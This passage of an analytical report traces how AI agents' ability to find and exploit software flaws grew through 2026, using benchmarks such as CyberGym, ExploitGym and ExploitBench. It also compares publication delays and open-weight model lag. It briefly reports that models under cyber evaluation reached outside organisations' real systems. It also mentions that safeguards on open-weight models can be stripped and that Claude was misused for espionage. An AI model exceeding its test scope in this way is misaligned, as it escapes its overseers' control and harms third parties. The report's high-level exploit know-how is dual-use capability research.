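CyberGym is a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in 188 open-source projects (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. In the main test, an agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the patch, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The typical program has about 387,000 lines of code. *CyberGym* cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a published flaw.

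Software scores each attempt by running the input on the program before and after the patch. The attempt succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes. If both versions crash, either the agent triggered something other than the intended flaw or the patch was incomplete. The attempt fails, but it may have revealed a new flaw.

Early scores were low and depended heavily on settings. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with extended reasoning, the best result in the paper. Four scaffolds using GPT-4.1 each scored between 7 and 10 percent, but they solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4 percent.

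Scores rose quickly in 2026. AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* lists 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 83.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.45 percent for a Microsoft system that combines several models and specialised agents. LLM Stats lists 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 in its June 2026 update. The Microsoft system scored about five points higher than Mythos Preview alone, which suggests that elaborate scaffolds now add little on this test.

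These scores measure how well agents reproduce known flaws. Without a description of the flaw, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.4 to 3.5 percent, so a high score on the main test doesn't show that an agent can find most flaws unaided.

Tests on the benchmark nevertheless uncovered new flaws. Agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched versions, and 35 of these still crashed the latest release. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues identified nine flaws that nobody had reported, which had been present for at least 969 days on average.

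The team then asked agents to search the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which the researchers traced to 7 new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, which they traced to 22. Four flaws appeared in both sets, so the search found 25 in all, bringing the whole project's total to 34. Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 did better on both the benchmark and this search, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

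### Which source came first

| Made public | Source | New flaws in real software |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | DARPA's semifinal results | 1, in SQLite |
| 1 November 2024 | Google's blog post on Big Sleep | 1, in SQLite, probably exploitable |
| June 2025 | CyberGym preprint | 34 in the 2026 version |
| 8 August 2025 | DARPA's final results | 18, later 25 |
| September 2025 | Team Atlanta's technical report | Describes several of the team's finds |
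| February 2026 | Preprint by Zhang and colleagues | The count of 25 |

The competition's semifinal was the first clear public demonstration in widely used software. Atlantis found a bug in SQLite that could crash the program, and Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* dates the official fix to 6 August 2024. DARPA (2024) announced the discovery five days later, and Openwall (2024) published a message on 16 August that pointed other developers to the details. Team Atlanta credits its hybrid system as a whole, so how much the language models contributed is uncertain here too.

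Google described its own discovery in November as the first public example of an agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Google's claim and Team Atlanta's can both be true, because Team Atlanta's bug caused only a crash. Google's post credits that bug with inspiring it to test SQLite. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* notes that other AI tools had already found different kinds of flaws.

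An attack paper provides earlier but weaker evidence that agents can find new flaws. The Illinois group's trial on real websites found one six months before the semifinal, but it was minor and on a single site.

The AI Cyber Challenge semifinal produced a new flaw in widely used software about ten months before the CyberGym preprint, and Big Sleep found one about seven months before it. Neither result came from an academic attack paper. The success rates are also hard to compare, because the nearly 40 systems in the semifinal made one real discovery between them.

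Academic publication was much slower. CyberGym appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and the preprint by Zhang and colleagues came 18 months after the SQLite discovery. A paper on PatchAgent, a repair agent, appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025, with a member of 42-b3yond-6ug among its authors. But it covered patching known flaws, so it would not have given readers early notice that agents could find new ones.

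### How much of an advantage attack papers keep

Like attack papers, tests on real software can work without an answer key, because a crash in the latest version of a program can reveal a flaw that the test's builders didn't know about. Atlantis earned no points under the semifinal rules for the flaw it found in SQLite, and CyberGym's agents found their first nine new flaws by accident.

The competition also involved at least as much effort as a typical attack paper. Finalists had a year between the two rounds to improve their systems, $150,000 each in model credits for development, and three unscored practice rounds. For finding flaws that crash programs, attack papers therefore have little remaining advantage over well-funded tests like this one.

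Security conference papers keep more of their lead over benchmarks where success is harder to detect automatically. CyberGym covers memory errors in C and C++ programs. The AI Cyber Challenge added Java and more types of flaw, but still relied on software to detect when a flaw had been triggered. Neither tested whether an agent could move through a company network or deceive an employee, or required it to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

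Automatic checks can also be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code write patches for the competition's flaws, 53 patches passed every automated test, but experts rejected 20 of them. Wang and colleagues also had to examine crashes by hand to determine which came from distinct new flaws.

Competitions are slow to organise, and each measures agents at only one point in time. Developers can rerun a benchmark for every new model, as Anthropic and others do with CyberGym. But a fixed set of tasks eventually stops distinguishing between the best systems. On Vals AI's *CyberBench*, a different test of finding and patching flaws, fewer than six percentage points separated the top nine models in November 2026. Searches of current software don't have this limit, though the number of flaws they find also depends on how many programs the agents search and how much money the testers spend.

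## Claude Mythos Preview and ExploitGym: writing exploits

The AI Cyber Challenge and CyberGym gave credit for making a program crash. Attackers usually want control of the program or the machine it runs on, which they get with an exploit, an attack that takes advantage of a flaw. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally, could write exploits for some of the world's best-protected software. The model's predecessor had nearly always failed at this. Two benchmarks of the same skill followed in May.

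### From a crash to control

Many serious flaws let an input make a program read or change memory it shouldn't. Triggering such a flaw often just crashes the program. An exploit writer has to control the effect precisely. This usually means gaining one ability at a time, such as reading a chosen part of memory and then changing it, until the program runs the attacker's instructions.

Modern software has several protections against this. Address randomisation moves code and data to new places in memory, so an attacker who can change any location does not know which one to change. A sandbox confines one component, such as the part of a browser that runs code from web pages, so that a break-in there does not spread. A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, so an attacker may have to combine several to get past all the protections.

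*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that exploitation has remained difficult for human researchers despite decades of work. It requires reasoning about what a program does in memory as it runs, which the source code does not show directly. The kernel, the core of an operating system, is even harder to exploit because other processes keep changing its memory, some flaws depend on timing the attacker cannot fully control, and a crash leaves few clues about what went wrong. Prices reflect this difficulty. According to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw in the deployed version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, even when the flaw is already public.

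A model's ability to find flaws can also differ from its ability to exploit them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, nearly matched the larger Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

### Anthropic's results in April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, whose success rate at writing exploits unaided had been close to zero.

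| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, several hundred attempts | 2 working exploits | 181 working exploits |
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, one run each | 1 crash at the third of five severity levels, none higher | Full control of 10 fully patched targets |
| 40 known Linux kernel flaws that the model picked from a list of 100 | Not reported | Exploits for more than half |

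The Firefox comparison is the most striking but the least realistic, because the target imitated one part of the browser without the sandbox and other protections that normally surround it. The 181 successes are successful attempts, not distinct flaws. Still, the difference between the two models on the same test is very large.

The team also had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws and exploit them. The team reported that the model succeeded in every major operating system and web browser, and that it also found flaws in cryptography libraries, web applications and closed-source software. In FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave full control to anyone who could reach the affected service over the internet. However, the usual protections did not apply to that part of the system.

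After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any flaw over a network, although it wrote nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also found a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer, but could not write a working exploit for it.

In most of these attacks, people only gave the model the program and a short request to find a flaw, then left it to work. Engineers without formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. For the browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first stage alone, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. An outside company had also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

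More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published, so it withheld most of the details. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before the company sent them to the software's maintainers. Contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports and exploits, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of notifying the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint can later prove only that Anthropic had a particular file in April, not that the exploit in the file works.

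Outsiders therefore could not verify many of the claims at first. AISI's cyber-range results that month were independent evidence of a more capable model, but they measured its ability to carry out whole intrusions, not to write exploits for hardened software.

### The two benchmarks of May 2026

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, public exploit benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's ability to write exploits. The two new benchmarks were much harder.

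ExploitGym, a follow-up to CyberGym, has 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must retrieve a hidden string that it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. A second AI model checks that the agent used the intended flaw. Testers can switch protections such as address randomisation on or off.

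In the main test, agents had two hours per task, with protections off. The team then repeated each agent's successful tasks with protections on.

| Model | Programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Total with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

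Mythos Preview solved 17.5 percent of the tasks without protections and about 5 percent with them. Standard protections stopped most of its exploits, but 45 still worked, which is a serious result. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel tasks, the hardest of the three groups.

The ranking depends partly on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 hidden strings and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, but many of these successes used a flaw other than the intended one. In some runs, the agent concluded that it could not exploit the given flaw and looked for another. These larger totals may matter more for judging how dangerous a model is, although an agent may have learned about some of the other flaws in old software from its training data.

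No one knows the highest possible score, because the benchmark has no reference exploits for many tasks and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. A model can also score low because it gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than its predecessor, because it often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped.

ExploitBench has fewer targets but measures partial progress. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, with all the engine's normal protections on, and gives the agent the patch that fixed each flaw. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 stages, grouped in five tiers, and software, rather than an AI judge, checks each stage. For example, an agent gets credit for reading memory only if it returns a random value that the checker has just placed there. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the best result counted.

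| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain some control inside the engine's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gain some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it is especially clear in these results. GPT-5.5 triggered about two-thirds of the flaws but never ran its own code in this set-up. A benchmark that only tested for crashes would have made the two leading models look fairly similar. A second version of the test, with reminders during the run, brought Mythos Preview's total to 21 flaws.

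The model may have seen public exploits for some of these flaws in training, but memorization does not easily explain all of its successes. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit, while the public ones worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the approach it used and dismissed it as too complex.

### Scores by November

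By September, a model had reached the maximum score on one of the two benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 percent for Claude Opus 5. The lower figures are probably averages over runs or stages, since neither is a whole number of flaws out of 41. Only the perfect score can be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 18.

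On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent, Mythos 5.1 30.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3 percent. The highest score so far is 48.5 percent, from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with restricted access (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026). OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without the six-hour limit, but says this made little difference because the models are fast. The May runs stopped after two hours, so their scores are not strictly comparable with these.

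OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the old flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra's score fell to 39.0 percent. Prior exposure may account for some of the fall, but the new flaws may also have been harder, and some may not be exploitable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when OpenAI loosened the limits on its runs, so memory alone does not explain Astra's advantage. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

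Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models undergoing cyber evaluations in 2026 reached the real systems of outside organisations. An evaluation run can therefore reveal more about a model than its score does. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

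### Universities and companies as co-authors

ExploitGym has 16 authors. Nine work at universities or the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and seven at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the University of California, Berkeley directed the project. The academic authors designed the benchmark and its methods, while the companies commented on the design, provided access to models and helped run some experiments.

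The results depended on the companies' help. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and OpenAI's normal safety filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit under the standard prompt. A university team without special access would have measured the filters instead of GPT-5.5's ability.

But the help also makes the evidence less independent. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both ExploitGym and Anthropic's April report. Cheng and colleagues say every model received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

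Anthropic's runs also had only one AI judge, based on Claude, to assess each success, while most models had two, with people settling disagreements. In a comparison with human experts, the Claude-based judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

ExploitBench divides the work more clearly. Its two authors are at Carnegie Mellon University, though Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd. Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the authors its transcripts to verify. In both cases, academics decided what counted as success, which makes the scores stronger evidence than Anthropic's own tests. But in neither case did a university discover a capability that the developer had missed.

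### What earlier papers had shown

Researchers were building systems to write exploits automatically long before language models could help. Wang and colleagues cite systems presented at NDSS in 2011 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2012. Brumley co-wrote both papers. Many such systems worked only for particular types of flaw or with some protections turned off.

Work on language models had mostly covered easier targets. In 2024, the Illinois group showed that GPT-4 could exploit published flaws, but these were mainly in web software and often had short public exploits. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. When told which flaw to attack, the agents exploited 32.5 to 67.5 percent of them. The results came out in May 2025, 11 months before Anthropic's report. However, Lee and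 Brumley describe the targets as web applications, which can be attacked without precise control of memory.

Wang and colleagues compare ExploitGym with 11 earlier security benchmarks. Only four include exploitation, and none of those covers a browser or the Linux kernel. In another study, which Lee and Brumley cite, language models crashed the Linux kernel using 56 percent of the flaws tested, but a crash is only the start of an exploit. Neither team tried to survey every conference paper, so an earlier paper at one of the four main security venues may have shown more.

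The academic work these teams cite therefore gave some warning that agents could exploit known flaws, but little sign that they would soon defeat the protections of browsers and operating systems. Anthropic's April report came about five weeks before the *ExploitBench* preprint, so the earliest of these three sources was a developer's own account. University researchers could hardly have shown the same result first without access to Mythos Preview. They would have found few exploits with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would have found some, mostly against software with its protections turned off.

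A narrower benchmark had shown a steadier rise. In 2025, Anthropic and outside collaborators began testing whether models could steal simulated funds from smart contracts, programs that manage cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues report that the total models could steal doubled every 1.1 months on average for models before Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months for later ones. In the May 2026 version, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million. The trend suggested that exploit writing was improving fast, but one large contract can make up most of the total, and success on smart contracts is weak evidence that a model can exploit browsers.

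Cheng and colleagues expected models of Mythos Preview's level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By November, models that anyone can download had part of that ability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM 5.3 on Firefox fixes that were public in the source code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An earlier version, GLM-5.1, had solved only 4 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in May. Defenders thus had about seven months' notice from Anthropic's report before researchers demonstrated browser exploits with a freely downloadable model.

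## The cases compared, and what publication delay costs

The table below gives the main dates for all six cases. Lead and warning times run from the day each result first became public. The browsing-agent case has two rows because its two papers had opposite outcomes.

| Case | Model | First public | Proceedings | First matching benchmark result | First documented real use | Lead time | Warning time |
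|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | GPT-4 | August 2023 | August 2024 | February 2026, on the same machines | Not established | At most 30 months | Unknown |
| Illinois paper on one-day flaws | GPT-4 | April 2024 | Still cited as a preprint in 2026 | March 2025 to February 2026 | September 2025, if GTG-1002 counts | 11 to 22 months | At most 17 months |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 3.5 and others | January 2025 | None confirmed | April 2026 | September 2025 | At most 15 months | At most 8 months |
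| Browsing agents: research and deception | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash | October 2024 | August 2025 | None identified | Unknown | Still open after 26 months | Unknown |
| Browsing agents: Halligan | GPT-4o | August 2025 | August 2025 | May 2025 | Probably by July 2025 | −2.5 months | Probably none |
| AI Cyber Challenge semifinal | Various | August 2024 | None (a competition) | June 2025 | Not established | About 10 months | Unknown |
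| Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None (a company report) | May 2026 | Not established | About 5 weeks | Unknown |

One of the six cases began with a DARPA competition and another with a company report from Anthropic, rather than with an attack paper. Of the five papers in the table, three showed a capability before any benchmark did: the Illinois paper, *Incalmo* and the KAIST study of deception. PentestGPT's 30 months is an upper limit, and a person carried out its commands. Halligan came out after a benchmark on which another agent had a similar score.

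The leads had different causes. The Illinois and KAIST papers covered attacks that the benchmarks of the time did not score, so a suitable new benchmark could have ended either lead quickly. Existing models did better with Incalmo because it gave them software to do the technical work. The teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had large budgets, and Anthropic had a model that outsiders could not use. Only Incalmo seems to have shown in advance what later models would do with ordinary tools.

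In nearly every case, early notice came from a preprint or an announcement. Only three of the seven results are known to have appeared at one of the four main security conferences, and all three were at USENIX. Dating a result by its proceedings can place it after benchmarks instead of before them, as it does for the Illinois group's paper on teams of agents.

Most of the warning times are unknown. Both figures in the table depend on GTG-1002's espionage campaign, so they are not independent. The campaign also matches the Illinois paper only loosely, because people supervised Claude, while the Illinois agents worked alone.

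The leads seem to shrink over time, from 11 to 22 months for the April 2024 preprint to five weeks for Anthropic's report in April 2026. Benchmark builders may have become faster, and in the latest case two researchers worked on both Anthropic's report and one of the benchmarks. But part of the trend arises because any recent lead that has already ended must be short. One that began in April 2026 and had ended by early December could not have lasted more than eight months.

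Six well-known cases, chosen by hand, cannot be used to estimate how often attack papers show a capability before benchmarks do. Even if the cases had been a random sample and the paper had come first in all six, a 95 percent confidence interval would include a true rate as low as 54 percent.

### Where the months go

The evidence in a paper is older than its publication date. The model may already have been on sale for months when the researchers tested it. They then have to write the paper, get it through review, resubmit it if it is rejected, give vendors time to fix any flaws, and wait for the conference.

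OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The PentestGPT preprint came out five months later and the proceedings version a year after that, so people who waited for the proceedings read about a 17-month-old model. The KAIST team tested models as they stood in July 2024, posted its preprint in October and published the following August. Writing and any remaining analysis took about three months, and publication came ten months after that.

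The Illinois paper on teams of agents took 21 months to go from preprint to proceedings. Some of that time was useful, because the published version also includes tests of o3, a model released after the preprint.

The delay for disclosure is hard to isolate because it can overlap with review. If a team reports a flaw when it submits the paper, disclosure may not delay publication in the proceedings at all, though it can delay the preprint. For serious flaws, a delay of four or five months is plausible, based on Anthropic's 135-day limit for releasing the details it withheld in April 2026.

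The wait from submission to publication depends on the venue and the review cycle. The table assumes that the conference accepts the paper at the first attempt.

| Venue | Wait from the earlier deadline | Wait from the later deadline |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | 25 August 2026 to mid-January 2027: about 5 months | 26 January to 11 August 2027: 6.5 months |
| ACM CCS 2026 | 14 January to 15 November 2026: 10 months | 29 April to 15 November 2026: 6.5 months |
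| IEEE S&P 2026 | 5 June 2025 to May 2026 at the latest: up to 11 months | 13 November 2025 to May 2026 at the latest: up to 6 months |
| NDSS 2027 | 6 May 2026 to 22 March 2027: 10.5 months | 19 August 2026 to 22 March 2027: 7 months |

As of early December 2026, the only deadline in the table that hasn't passed is USENIX's on 26 January. The later deadline usually means a shorter wait, except at USENIX, which publishes first-cycle papers early. For its 2026 meeting, the NDSS Symposium accepted 113 papers from the summer cycle and 152 from the autumn cycle. If the split were the same with the 2027 dates, the average accepted paper would wait about eight and a half months.

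A rejection can add more time than any other step. Suppose a team submitted a paper to USENIX in August 2026 and USENIX rejected it on 3 December. USENIX would not consider the paper again in January. But if ACM CCS follows the same calendar in 2027 as in 2026, the team could submit it there that month and publish it in November 2027, nearly 15 months after the first submission. A second rejection could push publication into 2028.

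### How old the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in published research fall behind the best available. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model read the search results and identified 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks. The study's categories were medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and everything else, with no separate category for security.

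Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. The version they used drew on 1,470 results for about 165 models. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model it tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

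The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, so researchers were moving to newer models more slowly than developers were improving them.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because only 18.4 percent of the papers with usable full texts gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a score for their model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, so their gap may not be typical.

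These figures do not measure publication lag, because the comparison stops at the date of the test. Anything developers release during review adds to the gap a reader faces. The authors also warn against attributing the difference between their estimates to peer review, since researchers may choose older models because of cost or access.

Attack papers probably test more capable models than the typical paper in this audit. Researchers who want to demonstrate an attack have a strong reason to use the most capable model available, since a weaker one may fail completely. Without GPT-4, the Illinois group would have had no attack to publish in April 2024. But this incentive has limits. Halligan used GPT-4o, which was about 15 months old when the paper came out.

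A much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old (about nine months) when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

Iacono selected the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so these medians are not estimates for research as a whole. Review is also not the only cause of the difference between articles and preprints, because different researchers wrote them about different questions. Some results were old even when publication was quick. One article came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old. A recent posting date is therefore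 weak evidence that a result is up to date.

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a public successor when the study appeared, but only three studies clearly reran their tests on a newer model before publication.

### From months to lost capability

A delay costs more when models are improving quickly. One way to estimate the cost uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the best models' time horizon doubles at a steady pace, it grows during a delay by this factor:

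*Growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

If the length of tasks the best model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it doubles about 2.55 times during a 12-month delay, which multiplies it by 5.9 (2^2.55). If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when the researchers ran their experiments, the best model at publication could handle tasks of almost six hours.

| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
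|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 21 months | 6.2 | 22 | 57 |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the 8-month doubling time in November 2025 and the 4.7-month one in February 2026. The second estimate covers models since late 2024, at an 80 percent success rate. Leaving out any single model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would mean growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 over a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they reflected a faster trend or a single jump.

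The institute's tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, so they do not measure whole intrusions. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To keep results comparable, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

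METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the 3.6-month figure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure is more recent than AISI's estimates, but it mostly covers software development tasks, which are only related to hacking. AISI calculated that METR's earlier results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure for cyber tasks.

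An independent reanalysis suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10 percent, the horizons would grow about 8-fold to 13-fold in a year instead of 10-fold. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used better human experts for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

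Another estimate for cyber tasks shows slower growth. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. At the 5.7-month rate, they grow by a factor of 4.3 during a year's publication delay.

Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens per task instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that is as much as ten months of progress. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, notes that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the increase may come from the second attempt.

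The doubling time should come from the same period as the delay. PentestGPT's one-year delay between preprint and proceedings, from August 2023 to August 2024, began before Lyptus's faster trend and ended before the period behind the 4.7-month estimate. Lyptus's two doubling times imply growth by factors of 2.3 and 4.3 over a year, both much less than the factor of 10 implied by METR's latest figure. The paper on agent teams was delayed 21 months, from June 2024 to March 2026, and most of that time falls within the period behind the 4.7-month estimate. That estimate implies that the best models' time horizon grew roughly 22-fold during the delay.

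The factor of 22 describes growth in the length of task that the best models can handle. A reader who treats an old result as current may underestimate the models by that much. The factor does not mean that agents had become 22 times better at exploiting the flaws in that paper, because a success rate cannot rise above 100 percent and an attack may depend on a skill that improves in jumps.

Publication delay matters more for reports of failure than for reports of success. If GPT-4 did exploit a flaw in 2024, agents can still do at least that much when the paper appears. But a claim that agents cannot do something may be out of date before anyone reads it. For example, the PentestGPT team wrote that fully automated penetration testing was out of reach. By the time its paper appeared in proceedings, the Illinois group's agents had attacked test websites without human help.

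Readers may not notice that a conclusion applies only to an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts in their audit drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. For forecasting, the model a paper used and when it was used therefore matter more than the paper's publication date.

### When attackers can use an open model

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them and block dangerous requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The time open models take to catch up therefore affects how soon attackers could repeat the results of a paper that used a closed model.

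In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the result on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

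Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Lyptus estimated a gap of 5.7 months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network.

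An average gap can hide larger differences between models and skills. Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company, did much worse in a joint British and American assessment in July that included exploit writing (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)). Those scores can't be converted directly into a lag in months, but they are a reason not to assume that every open model is only half a year behind.

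Price can make open models more attractive than their scores suggest. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. But that model was less capable, and repeated attempts do not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI did little to adapt the open models to its tests, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

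The gap before an open model catches up starts when the closed model is released, not when the paper is published. If security papers had the same median ages as the studies in Iacono's audit, a preprint would appear about two months after the release of the newest model it covers, leaving defenders roughly two to five months before an open model caught up. A journal article would appear 13 months after the release, when an equivalent open model had already been available for six to nine months. Conference papers may be faster or slower than these articles, but even a seven-month wait between submission and publication is long enough for an open model to catch up.

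Some attackers do not have to wait for an open model, as GTG-1002's use of Claude showed.

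## How much effort went into getting the result

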